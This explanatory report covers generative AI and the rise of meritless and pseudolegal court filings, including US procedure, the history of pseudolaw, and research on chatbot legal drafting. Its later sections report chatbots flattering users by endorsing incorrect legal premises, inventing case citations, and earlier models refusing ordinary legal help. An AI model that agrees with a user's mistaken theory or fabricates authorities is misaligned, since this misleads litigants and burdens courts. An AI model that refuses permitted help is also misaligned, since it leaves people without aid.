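# Generative AI and the volume of meritless and pseudolegal court filings

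## What a court filing is and when it lacks merit

Someone with no legal training can now describe a grievance to a generative AI chatbot and, within minutes, have a long draft lawsuit with the headings, numbered paragraphs and references to earlier decisions that courts expect. If it is filed, a judge must still read it, and the person or company it accuses must still answer it. Since chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022, judges in the United States and elsewhere have received filings that cite nonexistent cases or rely on pseudolaw, a body of false legal rules that imitates the language and ritual of law. This report begins with the US federal courts because most of the measurements come from them, as they keep uniform records of their civil cases.

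A filing is any document that someone submits to a court, from the complaint that opens a case to each later request. A person who conducts a case without a lawyer is called a self-represented litigant, or a "pro se" litigant in the United States and a "litigant in person" in England.

### From complaint to judgment

Suppose a warehouse worker believes that her employer fired her because of her race. No lawyer will take the case, so she sues on her own in one of the 94 federal district courts, where federal trials are held. She starts the case by filing a complaint. According to the U.S. Courts guide *Civil Cases*, it has to describe her injury, explain how the employer caused it, show that the court has jurisdiction (the legal power to hear the dispute) and ask for a remedy such as money.

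She also pays a fee. From December 2023 it was $405, made up of a $350 filing fee and a $55 administrative fee, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Court Fee Schedule*. The Judicial Conference's *Miscellaneous Fee Schedules* raise the administrative fee to $61 on December 1, 2026, which would bring the total to $411. If she cannot afford the fee, she can ask for a waiver, which courts call "in forma pauperis".

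Next she has 90 days to deliver the complaint and a summons to the employer. If she has a fee waiver, the court must have a US marshal or another appointed person deliver them for her. These rules appear in the University of Iowa's *Title II. Commencing an Action; Service of Process, Pleadings, Motions, and Orders*, an online text of part of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The summons warns the employer that failing to respond will lead to a default judgment, in which the worker wins because nobody opposed her. Even a defendant who is sure a suit is nonsense therefore has to respond, generally within 21 days.

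The employer can respond with an answer, which sets out its defenses, or a motion to dismiss. A motion is a request for a court order, and a motion to dismiss often argues that the complaint "fails to state a claim," meaning that the law offers no remedy even if everything in the complaint is true. If the case survives, the judge sets a timetable for discovery, when each side must hand over documents and can question witnesses under oath. Either side may then move for summary judgment, arguing that no factual dispute needs a trial and that the law clearly favors its side. Most cases end in such a ruling or a settlement, according to the U.S. Courts guide for journalists. Trials are rare with or without a lawyer. Gough and Taylor Poppe found in *(Un)Changing Rates of Pro Se Litigation in Federal Court* (2020) that 1.1% of non-prisoner cases with lawyers on both sides reached trial, compared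 with 0.5% of those in which only the plaintiff had no lawyer.

Between these milestones, either party can ask for things like more time, a document that the opponent is withholding, or a second look at an earlier ruling. Each request requires a motion that states its grounds "with particularity" and the order sought, under Rule 7 in the University of Iowa's *Title III. Pleadings and Motions (Rules 7-16)*. The opponent usually responds, and the judge has to grant or deny even a weak motion, if only in a sentence. Each of these steps adds a docket entry, which is one line in the court's record of the case, and researchers count these entries to estimate how much work a case creates.

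### Why courts cannot decline to read

In February 2023, the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received so many machine-written stories that it temporarily stopped taking submissions. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) contrasts the magazine with federal courts, which may not turn away cases wholesale. Only Congress can create more permanent federal judgeships. Under Rule 5(d)(4), a clerk must not refuse a filing solely because its form is wrong, so someone with legal authority has to look at the contents.

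Courts must read a self-represented litigant's filings generously. The rule goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Haines v. Kerner* (1972). Officials had put Haines, an Illinois prisoner, in solitary confinement after he hit another inmate with a shovel. He sued without a lawyer, alleging that the officials had denied him due process and that sleeping on a cell floor with only blankets had worsened a foot injury and a circulatory ailment. Two lower courts threw out his complaint, but the Supreme Court revived it, holding such complaints to "less stringent standards than formal pleadings drafted by lawyers". The Court took no position on the merits of his claims.

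In practice, a judge looks past a wrong label or missing heading and checks whether the text contains a valid claim. This takes longer than reading a lawyer's complaint because the judge has to do some of the sorting a lawyer would have done. In *Haines*, the court applied a lenient test of its day, under which a complaint survived unless the plaintiff could prove "no set of facts" that would justify relief. Federal complaints now have to be factually plausible, as Shah and Levy point out, while most state courts require only that a complaint tell the other side what the dispute is about. A federal judge may therefore forgive the warehouse worker's clumsy prose but cannot supply facts she left out.

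### What it means to lack merit

People who complain about bad lawsuits often use several terms interchangeably. The differences between these terms determine what a court may do about a case and which cases a statistic about "bad" lawsuits includes.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Losing | The claim had a real chance, but the other side won | A jury hears the worker and her manager, and believes the manager |
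| Meritless | No reasonable prospect of success in law or on the facts | She sues for race discrimination because the manager was rude to everyone |
| Frivolous | No arguable basis in law or fact | She sues the judge for damages over a ruling, although judges are immune from such suits |
| Vexatious | Said of a person whom a court has found to sue or file repeatedly without merit, or to harass | She brings the same failed claim eight more times |
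| Pseudolegal | Relies on false rules that imitate law and that courts reject | A borrower argues that a debt binds only the borrower's name in capital letters |

The categories overlap. Every frivolous claim is also meritless, and pseudolegal arguments are usually frivolous, but a vexatious litigant may occasionally have a good claim. The hardest distinction to draw is between a claim that fails and one that is frivolous, and the leading authority on it is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Neitzke v. Williams* (1989).

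Harry Williams was an Indiana prisoner with a brain tumor that affected his balance. He said that doctors at a reformatory refused to treat it, that officials assigned him to make garments, and that when he stopped working they moved him to a worse cell house without a hearing. He sued five officials and asked for a fee waiver. A district judge dismissed the whole complaint as frivolous before any official had to respond, reasoning that it failed to state a claim. An appeals court agreed that the complaint about the transfer was frivolous, because prisoners plainly have no constitutional right to stay in a particular wing. The medical claim as written might well fail too, because Williams had not alleged the "deliberate indifference" that the Constitution requires, but the judges could not be certain that he had no rational argument against two of the five officials.

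The Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the appeals court. It held that a complaint is frivolous when it "lacks an arguable basis either in law or in fact", and that a claim can fail without being frivolous. For example, the Court had recently found, also unanimously, that a civil rights complaint stated a claim after a lower court had dismissed it for failing to state one. The test also lets judges reject "fantastic or delusional scenarios" outright, whereas on an ordinary motion to dismiss they must take the plaintiff's facts as true.

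The Court reasoned that the filing fee and the fear of sanctions (penalties for misconduct in a case) deter most people from bringing hopeless suits. A fee waiver removes part of that deterrent, so judges use this test to screen fee-waived cases. Congress has since tightened the statute, and a court now "shall dismiss" a fee-waived case that it finds frivolous, according to *Pillco v. Sessions*, a 2017 appeals court order reproduced by the legal research company Alexi. Congress also extended that duty to fee-waived cases that fail to state a claim. This removed much of the protection that Williams had won, though courts still use the definition of "frivolous" from his case.

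The officials in *Neitzke* had asked for a broader rule to stop what they called a flood of frivolous prisoner litigation. The Court declined, but it acknowledged that such litigation does harm, including to other plaintiffs, because a good complaint may get too little attention or be hard to spot among many bad ones.

### Why a false citation does not settle the matter

Lawyers support an argument by citing earlier decisions. The citation for Williams's case is "490 U.S. 319", which refers to page 319 of volume 490 of the Supreme Court's published reports. Chatbots sometimes produce citations in this form that match no real decision.

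A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. The model calculates how likely each possible next fragment of text is, picks one, adds it, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Further training makes the answers more helpful and accurate but doesn't change this basic process. If *Neitzke* appears in thousands of the training documents, the model will usually reproduce its citation correctly. For an obscure ruling, the model may have learned the citation pattern (two names, a volume, a page, a year) far better than the details, and it can fill that pattern with plausible names and numbers. Prediction alone doesn't involve looking up the case. Many chatbots can now search the web or a legal database before they answer, which helps when they use it, but they can still misdescribe a real decision they find.

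A fabricated citation is therefore evidence about how someone prepared a document, but weak evidence about the merit of the claim inside. If the warehouse worker has an email in which her manager gives her race as the reason for firing her, her claim is strong even if her brief cites an invented appeals court decision for the rule that employers may not do this. Genuine cases support the rule, although the invented one may earn her a fine. The litigant who sues a judge for damages over a ruling could accurately quote half a dozen real Supreme Court decisions on due process, and the complaint would still fail because the judge is immune.

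Fabricated citations are also easier to find than meritless claims. Anyone with a legal database can check in a minute or two whether a case exists, while judging merit takes knowledge of the law and a careful reading of the facts. Tallies of fabricated citations are therefore easier to compile than counts of meritless claims, but cannot substitute for such counts.

### Who went without a lawyer before 2022, and why

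Self-representation in the federal courts showed little sustained growth before chatbots, though people already worried that it was rising. Gough and Taylor Poppe examined all of the roughly 5.5 million civil cases filed from 1999 to 2018. About 28% involved at least one self-represented party, but two thirds of those were prisoners' cases, which follow separate rules. Among non-prisoner cases, the share averaged 11.7%, ranging from 9.9% in 2006 to 13.8% in 2012, and a statistical test found no trend. Shah and Levy put the share at about 11%, or some 23,000 cases a year, from fiscal year 2005 through 2022, after which it rose.

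Michalski (2022) reports a much higher share, with self-represented litigants filing more than a quarter of recent non-prisoner cases. Mass litigation probably explains the difference. In fiscal year 2020, the Northern District of Florida recorded 196,000 self-represented filings, over 1,400 times its usual level. Shah and Levy exclude that episode because it had little in common with individuals deciding to sue. The 11% figure is the better baseline for studying what chatbots changed.

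Rates of self-representation vary widely by type of case. In Gough and Taylor Poppe's data, a third of civil rights cases outside employment had a self-represented party, as did a fifth of employment discrimination cases, compared with 2% of product liability cases. They link this pattern to lawyers' incentives. Plaintiffs' lawyers consider whether they will recover their costs when choosing cases, so a person with a valid claim to a small sum may find no lawyer willing to take it.

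Surveys suggest that this happens to many people. The Legal Services Corporation's *The Justice Gap Report* (2022), based on a survey of about 5,000 adults, found that 46% of low-income Americans who had not sought legal help for a problem gave cost as a reason. Of all low-income respondents, 53% doubted that they could find a lawyer they could afford. *Low-Income Americans Face Immense Justice Gap*, the corporation's announcement of the results, reported that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. The free legal aid organizations that the corporation funds turn away 49% of the requests they receive, according to a summary by the Pennsylvania Legal Aid Network. The corporation has an interest in showing the need for legal aid because it funds it, and most of these problems would never belong in a federal court. Even with a large discount,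 the figures describe millions of people whose only alternative to a chatbot is no help.

Self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time from 1998 to 2017, according to a University of Chicago study cited in the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Some of these plaintiffs had no lawyer because every lawyer they asked thought the claim was bad. Others had a decent claim but missed a deadline or never found the evidence that a lawyer would have demanded in discovery, so the loss rate is not the share of claims that lacked merit. Experiments that assign legal help at random could in principle separate the effect of a weak claim from the effect of having no lawyer, but Gough and Taylor Poppe describe the results of these experiments as mixed, and the effect of going without a lawyer seems to vary between kinds of court.

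## What pseudolaw claims and how it spread before AI

Some self-represented litigants lose because they rely on legal rules that do not exist. They learned these rules from a video, a seminar or a template they bought. Under the supposed rules, taxes are optional, or a borrower can cancel a bank loan by sending the right letter. The fullest judicial account of such beliefs comes from a divorce case in Edmonton, Alberta.

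Crystal Meads sued for divorce after 31 years of marriage. Her husband, Dennis, would not cooperate, so in 2012 she asked for a single judge to manage the case, which is a routine request. Dennis had no lawyer. In his documents, he appointed the judge as his fiduciary (someone legally bound to act in his interest) and set fines for anyone who used his name. He also included a contract between "DENNIS LARRY MEADS" and "::Dennis-Larry: Meads::", under which he could pay family support from a $100 billion account at the public treasury. At the hearing, he declared that as a "child of God" he was not subject to the law and walked out, according to a case summary by the law firm JSS Barristers, *Meads v Meads, 2012 ABQB 571*.

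In *Meads v. Meads* (2012), Justice Rooke granted the wife's request and also wrote 736 paragraphs on her husband's theories. He had found 149 Canadian judgments about similar ones. He named the theories "organized pseudolegal commercial arguments", or OPCA, because promoters package and sell them, and lawyers now call the people who use them OPCA litigants. According to Donald Netolitzky's *After the Hammer* (2019), Dennis Meads dropped the theories and hired a lawyer for a time. Netolitzky, who has written most of the history of pseudolaw in Canada, is a lawyer for the court that decided *Meads*, so he has unusual access to the files but also a stake in how well the ruling worked.

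### The strawman and the secret account

Believers in the strawman theory hold that when a government registers a birth and issues a birth certificate, it creates a second legal person, the "strawman", whose name is the child's name in capital letters. They say that taxes, debts and traffic tickets belong to the strawman and that the human being owes nothing. They treat the capital letters on bills and court papers as proof.

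Someone who uses this theory files papers that treat the two as separate. He may add colons and hyphens to his name, sign as "John of the family Smith", or return mail addressed to JOHN SMITH as if it were for someone else. He expects the judge to conclude that the case is against the wrong party. In a 2020 Alberta custody dispute, a woman who wanted to represent the mother said she had two halves, and that the flesh-and-blood one was beyond the government's reach, according to JSS Barristers, *AVI v MHVB, 2020 ABQB 489*.

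Courts reject the strawman theory because a birth certificate records a person's birth and does not create a second person. Writing a name in capital letters is a typographical convention that does not change whom the name refers to. The theory is also inconsistent in a self-serving way, since it assigns the mortgage to the strawman while letting the human being live in the house.

A second theory claims that the government keeps a secret account in the strawman's name, and that a technique called "Accept for Value", or A4V, unlocks it. The user writes "accepted for value" on a bill, signs it and sends it back, expecting the treasury to pay. There is no such account. Rooke found so little reasoning behind the procedure that he compared it to an "unlocking spell". In 2014, New Brunswick's Court of Appeal reviewed a Quebec-based A4V ring and decided that the scheme defied logic and that the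 borrowers knew it. It ordered them to pay the lender's legal costs.

Some pseudolegal arguments start from a real law. Some Canadian shops had customers sign an IOU, sold it to a third party, and then delivered defective goods or nothing. In 1970 Canada's parliament required such IOUs to carry the words "Consumer Purchase", which let cheated customers refuse to pay the third party. Decades later, a musician, Elio Di Iorio, decided that anyone could pay a bill by signing it and writing "Consumer Purchase" on it. He lost in Ontario's Court of Appeal in 2011 after arguing that he had paid more than $176,000 of debt this way.

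### Silence as a contract

A defendant who ignores a lawsuit can lose by default. Pseudolaw extends this rule to ordinary letters. The sender mails someone a list of terms with a deadline and treats the lack of a reply as a binding agreement. Netolitzky, in *Organized Pseudolegal Commercial Arguments as Magic and Ceremony* (2018), describes several uses. A "Notice of Understanding, Intent, and Claim of Right" announces that the sender has opted out of legislation unless the government rebuts it. A "fee schedule" sets prices for lawful acts, such as charging a police officer $10,000 for stopping the sender's car.

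In the Alberta case *Perreal v Knibb* (2014), Perreal sent Knibb a "Statement of Claim with Notice and Demand". It gave Knibb 30 days to disprove alleged misconduct, after which the document supposedly became a contract and a bill for the amount claimed. Rooke, who also heard this case, held that nobody has to answer a statement of claim that the sender has not filed in a court, according to JSS Barristers, *Perreal v Knibb, 2014 ABQB 15*.

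In contract law, silence usually means there is no deal. The standard authority is *Felthouse v. Bindley* (1862), an English case in which an uncle offered to buy his nephew's horse and wrote that he would consider the horse his own if he heard nothing more. The nephew did not reply, and the court found no contract. Rooke notes limited exceptions, such as when a person uses a service that someone has offered. Without the general rule, everyone would have to read and refuse every offer that came in the mail.

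Promoters defend their version with a Latin maxim from *Black's Law Dictionary* that translates as "He who does not deny, admits." Netolitzky found that they leave out the entry's next words, "A well-known rule of pleading." The maxim is a rule for how judges read the papers in a lawsuit, and has nothing to do with forming contracts. He separates mistakes like this, which a judge can answer by supplying the missing words, from theories with no legal source, which he compares to magic. A4V is a theory of the second kind, and it is hard to see what correction would persuade someone who believes in it.

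### Courts that supposedly need consent

Other litigants try to stop the case before it begins. They file a notice denying the court's jurisdiction, or demand in court that the judge prove it, and expect the judge to give up the case. Some claim that the court is secretly a military or admiralty tribunal, that the judge's oath is defective, or that the courtroom displays the wrong coat of arms. Others say that they belong to an exempt group or that they never agreed to the laws in question.

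The Australian legal scholar Joe McIntyre describes an example from *Georganas v Georganas* in a 2025 article excerpted in *Pseudolaw and GenAI* (2025). A promoter called out from the public gallery that the judge was under arrest for treason and was "trading in necromancy" by treating dead people in the courtroom. The dead people were probably strawmen, which some promoters describe as dead legal fictions.

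A court's power comes from the constitution and statutes. If it depended on consent, defendants could avoid conviction by withholding it. Rooke held that Alberta's superior court has inherent authority that a litigant cannot remove by argument, and that arguments denying it are frivolous by nature. These arguments can also hurt the litigant's case. For example, someone who tells a judge that firearms laws do not apply to him has supplied evidence that he broke them on purpose.

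### Paying a mortgage with a homemade note

People combine these theories. Suppose a borrower who owes $200,000 on his mortgage has stopped paying and buys a set of templates from a promoter.

In his first letter, the borrower demands that the lender produce the original contract with its "wet ink" signature and prove that it has not sold the debt and that it lent something of value. The last demand draws on a conspiracy theory that banks create loans "from thin air" and so give the borrower nothing. The lender replies with a copy of the contract and a statement of the balance. In further letters, the borrower claims that this reply was inadequate and that the lender has therefore agreed that he owes nothing. Promoters call this procedure the "Three Letters" or "Five Letters".

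To be safe, he also writes a promissory note (a signed promise to pay) for $200,000, mails it to the lender and declares the mortgage discharged. He quotes the English judge Lord Denning, who said courts treat a promissory note as cash. When the lender sues to take the house, he files the letters and the note as his defense.

These arguments fail because the lender can prove the loan with ordinary records, and it provided something of value when its money paid for the house. Lord Denning's remark helps someone collecting on a note, but it does not require a lender to accept a new promise from someone who has already broken one. The borrower still owes $200,000 after writing the note. If notes did count as payment, he could settle the first note with a second and the second with a third, which Rooke in a later case called "a conga line of promissory notes". Scotland's highest civil court has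 also rejected the argument.

The thin-air theory has one real decision behind it, which is rare in pseudolaw. In a 1968 Minnesota case, *First National Bank of Montgomery v. Daly*, a bank failed to recover a debt because it had supposedly provided no money. A higher court's ruling the next year left the decision with no legal force, but promoters still cite it. A borrower who looks up the case will find that the bank lost, but has to search further to learn about the later ruling.

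James Knutson of Alberta began using pseudolaw against his credit card and mortgage debts in 2016, according to a judgment quoted in *Knutson, Mayan Calendar and Postal Court* (2024). Another Alberta case, *Servus Credit Union Ltd. v. Parlee* (2015), involved the "WeRe Bank", a supposed British bank run by a man calling himself Peter of England. The bank gave subscribers checks that appeared to be worth large sums but promised only "Re", which it defined as "units of time and space". The Parlees lost their home, and the judge declined to order them to pay costs, saying that they "have lost enough already".

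### From American protest movements to the rest of the world

Pseudolaw in the United States dates from the 1970s. Netolitzky, in *The History of the Organized Pseudolegal Commercial Argument Phenomenon in Canada* (2016), traces it to right-wing militias, the racist Aryan Nations, and the extremist religious movement Christian Identity. Tax protesters also developed it. It found a wider audience in the 1980s, when many farmers could not pay their debts. The best-known American adherents call themselves Sovereign Citizens, and a parallel "Moorish" movement later grew in Black communities.

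Canada had its own tradition of pseudolaw. From the 1950s, Gerrald Hart, a Winnipeg electronics shop owner, sent in tax returns with entries like "nil" and "no aspects or prospects". Prosecutors charged him with failing to file, but Manitoba's Court of Appeal acquitted him in 1959 because the majority considered his document a tax return even though it was unsigned. Other Canadians copied his method for decades, though later courts rejected it.

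Around 2000, Eldon Warman brought the American theories to Canada's "Detaxers", who mainly wanted to avoid income tax. Robert Menard, a former street comedian, then built the Freemen-on-the-Land movement around these theories. Its members leaned left, and many were environmentalists or marijuana activists, so people with nearly opposite politics now used the same ideas. In the late 2000s, Canadian versions spread to Britain and other Commonwealth countries. Germany's far-right Reichsbürger combined similar ideas with a claim that the modern German state is invalid. People in Australia and New Zealand adopted theories from both the United States and Canada and added their own.

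Pseudolaw's content changed little as it spread. Of the judgments that Rooke used in *Meads*, 57% involved Detaxers and under 7% clearly involved Freemen, yet courts later used the ruling successfully against Freemen. Netolitzky had expected promoters to study *Meads* and invent arguments around it, but by 2019 they had produced little beyond new versions of free-money schemes. He suggests that pseudolaw spreads best as a complete alternative legal system, in which a hidden true law competes with a corrupt official one, because its parts support each other and fit many grievances. This reading of the history is plausible, though he leaves it to social scientists to explain why the strawman theory survived when equally useless theories died out.

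The movements themselves have been less durable. In *The Dead Sleep Quiet*, Netolitzky reports that the Detaxers and Freemen stayed largely inactive even when conditions seemed ideal for a revival. In the next part of his history, *New Hosts for an Old Disease*, he reports that new Canadian groups formed amid economic stress and the COVID-19 pandemic but had comparatively little success.

### Sellers, debtors and believers

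Courts and researchers call the promoters "gurus". Russell Porisky, the most successful Detaxer, recruited about 800 "students" through multilevel marketing. They typically paid him and his fellow "educators" 7% of their income to learn how to avoid tax. A later promoter known as John Spirit sold information packages for $250 to $3,000. Menard charged $200 to join a plan in which subscribers would pay $250 a month for a debit card loaded with $2,500, but the card never appeared. A group called One People's Public Trust promised each subscriber $10 billion in gold and, when it did not arrive, said that aliens were holding it.

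Some sellers may believe what they teach. Dean Clifford, a leading Freeman, announced from jail that *Meads* did not apply to him. He had read a publisher's faulty summary that referred to Dennis Meads as "Taxpayer", and he did not consider himself a taxpayer. He may have been performing for paying followers, but he could just as easily have made a sincere mistake because he had never learned to read a judgment.

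Some customers mainly want a result. They may be desperate, like a family about to lose its house, or greedy, and many give up when the theory fails. A man named Biever, charged with bank robbery in Alberta, dropped his pseudolegal defense, which he called "ill-advised", after reading *Meads*.

Committed believers are much harder to dissuade because they hold that the state is illegitimate and can interpret every defeat as further evidence of corruption. Adam Gauthier, for example, contested tickets for driving without a license, insurance or registration by arguing that he was "travelling" rather than driving. He kept bringing such claims until an Alberta court restricted his right to file. Psychiatrists who studied Freemen and Sovereign Citizens attributed their views to extreme politics reinforced by small, closed communities. Members' formulaic language can sound delusional, and some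 doctors have misdiagnosed them as mentally ill.

Researchers disagree about how innocent the customers are. Some Canadian legal academics have asked whether many are naive people who came across false law while looking for help. Netolitzky thinks this is mostly wrong, because the material is so amateurish and conspiratorial that a reasonable layperson should distrust it. McIntyre puts more weight on the legal system's archaic language and rituals, which make real law hard to tell from an imitation. Netolitzky's argument depends on the material looking dubious, so it would be weaker if the same theories came in professional prose.

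### False liens and other harassment

People can also use pseudolaw to retaliate against others, for example by filing false liens. A lien is a claim on someone's property as security for a debt, and it usually goes into a public register. Registries generally record these claims without investigating whether the debts are real. Someone who wants revenge on a police officer can send him a fee schedule, treat his silence as agreement, calculate what he supposedly owes and register a lien for that amount. Although the debt is imaginary, the entry can delay a house sale or a loan until the officer gets it removed.

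Rooke suggested that judges could award punitive damages against people who file liens based on these one-sided agreements. He had read a 2005 political science article on how American states had responded to the practice, which the article's title calls "paper terrorism". In *Organized Pseudolegal Commercial Arguments in Canadian Inter-Partner Family Law Court Disputes*, Netolitzky reports finding few Canadian cases in which people used pseudolaw against a spouse or partner. People mostly use the theories against governments and institutions, so the divorce that produced the leading judgment was an unusual setting for them.

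People who use pseudolaw also target local governments in Australia and New Zealand. A 2025 article by Stephen Young and Harry Hobbs, also excerpted in *Pseudolaw and GenAI*, describes people who serve councillors with warrants from invented courts and send offices large numbers of letters. In May 2024 the city council of Hamilton, New Zealand, received a letter calling fluoride in drinking water an illegal medical experiment. The letter contained no clear question, but the council had to respond because the sender had submitted it as an official information request.

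### How many cases there were

Canada has the most careful count of pseudolaw cases. By February 2016 Netolitzky had found 712 reported judgments, 250 of them issued after *Meads*. By 2019 he had raised the number that predated *Meads* to 533, so Rooke's 149 were little more than a quarter of those. Such cases are hard to find because judges had no common label for them before 2012, and even afterwards only 172 (33.6%) of the relevant judgments mentioned *Meads*. That implies about 510 judgments in roughly the six years after the ruling, or about 80 a year nationwide.

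The true number of attempts was higher, because most pseudolegal litigation never leads to a reported judgment. From 2013, clerks at Rooke's court also rejected documents with telltale features such as a duplicate name in capitals, which stopped 95% of attempts to start pseudolegal suits there. Even so, the movement was probably small. A widely repeated 2012 estimate put the number of Canadian adherents at up to 30,000, but Netolitzky thinks a tenth of that is more realistic, since promoters' seminars usually drew only dozens of people.

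The Australian figures are larger and much less precise. UniSA (2025), the University of South Australia's August 2025 announcement of McIntyre's article, refers to "hundreds of cases in NSW [New South Wales] alone in the past six months" but does not name the courts or explain how the cases were found. Even 200 cases in six months would be about 400 a year in one state, five times the Canadian rate, though the figure may include hearings and filings that never produced a published judgment.

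The New South Wales figure also comes from 2025, more than two years after chatbots came into wide use, so it cannot show how common pseudolaw was before them. Pseudolaw was already growing by then. Young and Hobbs describe a significant rise during the pandemic, when people used it to resist public health measures.

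## How a chatbot turns a grievance into a court filing

Before chatbots, a person with a grievance and no lawyer had to write the court papers alone or, like many followers of pseudolaw, copy a promoter's template. A chatbot writes a new document based on the user's story, and it will write another each time the judge rules against the user. The warehouse worker is again an example, in the version where her claim has no merit because her manager was rude to everyone.

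### Telling the story

Suppose a worker tells a chatbot that her manager shouted at her for months and then fired her, and that she believes he did it because of her race. She leaves out that he shouted at everybody, because she does not realize it matters. An employment lawyer would soon ask how he treated her coworkers, since a discrimination claim depends on whether he treated her worse because of her race.

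Chatbots often fail to ask the questions a lawyer would need to ask. In *DLawBench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 26 language models play the lawyer in simulated consultations. Legal experts wrote two versions of each of 461 Chinese and American court cases, one describing the client's beliefs in everyday language and the other describing what the court found. A simulated client answered from the first version. Each model had up to ten turns before it wrote a legal memo, and a panel of AI models graded the conversation and the memo against both versions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the top-ranked model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 0.576 for asking the questions the experts considered necessary, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.355. Models did worse when the client was deferential or reluctant to talk, as many real clients are. Human experts agreed with 95.5% of the panel's decisions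 in a sample, so the grading seems sound, but a simulated client only roughly approximates a frightened person.

Practicing lawyers noticed the same failure. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), four attorneys reviewed ten chatbot conversations each. A personal injury lawyer said the chatbots did not ask car accident victims about neurological injuries, although clients tend to mention only broken bones or whatever seems most serious to them. The sample was small, but the immigration and foreclosure lawyers also said the chatbots failed to ask important questions.

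Most tests of legal AI use questions in which a lawyer has already selected and ordered the facts. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) argue that these tests measure performance under the best conditions, because self-represented litigants leave out important facts or bury them in a long narrative. They cite research in which models silently filled in missing details 41.1% of the time. They also added typos or irrelevant sentences about scenery to 100 multiple-choice law exam questions, which generally lowered the scores of three small OpenAI models. Larger models may cope better with typos, but no model can use a fact the user leaves out unless it asks for it.

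### Choosing a legal theory

The chatbot next matches the story to legal categories. It might suggest race discrimination, a hostile work environment and intentional infliction of emotional distress, all real grounds for a lawsuit. The user's mistakes about the law can enter at this point. For example, someone who asks how to word a promissory note that will discharge a mortgage wrongly assumes that such a note would work.

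Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Legal Fictions* that GPT-4 and other early chatbots often answered as though a user's incorrect legal assumption were true.

Newer results are mixed. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems that search a body of law before answering, using the European Union's data protection regulation and Luxembourg's civil code. One question asked how the regulation requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The regulation has no such requirement, but many systems accepted the premise and built on it. With one of two search methods, GPT-5 made no unsupported claims on the 13 false-premise questions in this set. But when a legal expert wrote new questions, 23% to 39% of GPT-5's answers to the false-premise ones contained at least one unsupported claim, compared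 with 6% to 23% for the older GPT-4. Some of these claims may have been harmless, since the measure counts any unsupported claim, not only an accepted false premise. Across all the new questions, GPT-5 usually contradicted the law less often than GPT-4 did.

A related problem is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with the user's beliefs rather than correct them. It is hard to spot in legal advice because the model can use accurate legal knowledge to support an untested theory. Zhang and colleagues call the result "professionally packaged error". In one of their cases, where a client complained about unpaid performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95% of the relevant facts and put nothing in its memo that the conversation did not support. It still scored zero on the legal issues because it never checked whether any contract or policy promised the performance pay before adopting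 the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages.

Newer models are better at this, though progress is gradual. The combined score for correcting the client's account and resolving the legal issues rose from 0.499 for GPT-5.2 to 0.562 for GPT-5.5, and from 0.272 for DeepSeek's R1 to 0.415 for its later V4-Pro.

A chatbot can also help with a user's goal without first checking whether it makes sense. When users in the audit by Escher and colleagues asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several leading models recommended steps that would halt it, such as filing for bankruptcy. A foreclosure lawyer objected that the first step is to find out what the homeowner can afford. Someone who cannot keep the house might be better off using any delay to sell it privately for more money.

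### Drafting the complaint

Once it has a theory, the chatbot can produce a correctly formatted complaint within seconds, with a separate count for each legal claim and a list of remedies. Early chatbots often declined such requests or told the user to see a lawyer. To measure how this changed, Escher and colleagues took 65 court rulings on whether someone had practiced law without a license, turned the facts into conversations and ran them through 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. In 58.4% of the responses, the model gave advice or did drafting that courts reserve for lawyers, and newer models did so more often. An AI model classified the responses, and its classifications matched those of human reviewers only moderately well, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentage.

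Company policy probably explains part of the change. In 2023, Anthropic's published principles instructed its model to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer instead. The 2026 version compares the model to a "brilliant friend" who has a lawyer's knowledge. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, although Haiku is a smaller model and the two differ in other ways. The change has benefits as well as risks, because a refusal does little to help a person who cannot afford a lawyer.

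A complaint needs plausible facts as well as the right format. Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026) argues that language models are better at writing fluent, citation-heavy prose than at setting out what happened to a particular person. The worker's draft might contain three pages on discrimination law, followed only by the claim that the manager "acted with racial animus". A judge will disregard that claim because it states a conclusion without supporting facts.

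The remedies listed in the draft can also be wrong. The draft might ask the judge to have the manager prosecuted, which a court cannot order in a civil case because prosecutors make that decision. It might also name an unrealistic sum. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, described a plaintiff who had slipped and fallen in a store and wanted $700,000, far more than the case was worth. When she asked whether the figure had come from ChatGPT, the plaintiff mumbled "Well …", according to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026). By contrast, attorneys in the audit by Escher and colleagues criticized chatbots for setting opening demands too low. They also criticized chatbots for suggesting that a user threaten to report an insurer to its regulator, which one lawyer thought might count as extortion.

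### Adding authorities

The user now asks the chatbot for cases that support the claim. The measured rate at which chatbots invent cases depends on the model and the test. When Dahl and colleagues asked models direct questions about randomly chosen federal cases, the share of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Meta's Llama 2. Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. They also overstate the problem in drafting, where the model selects the cases and tends to cite well-known ones.

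In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, asking for documents like those in which courts had found fabricated citations. They checked more than 8,000 case citations against legal databases and counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the volume and page numbers. One citation, for example, gave the name "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" for a page where *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* appears. The fabrication rate fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

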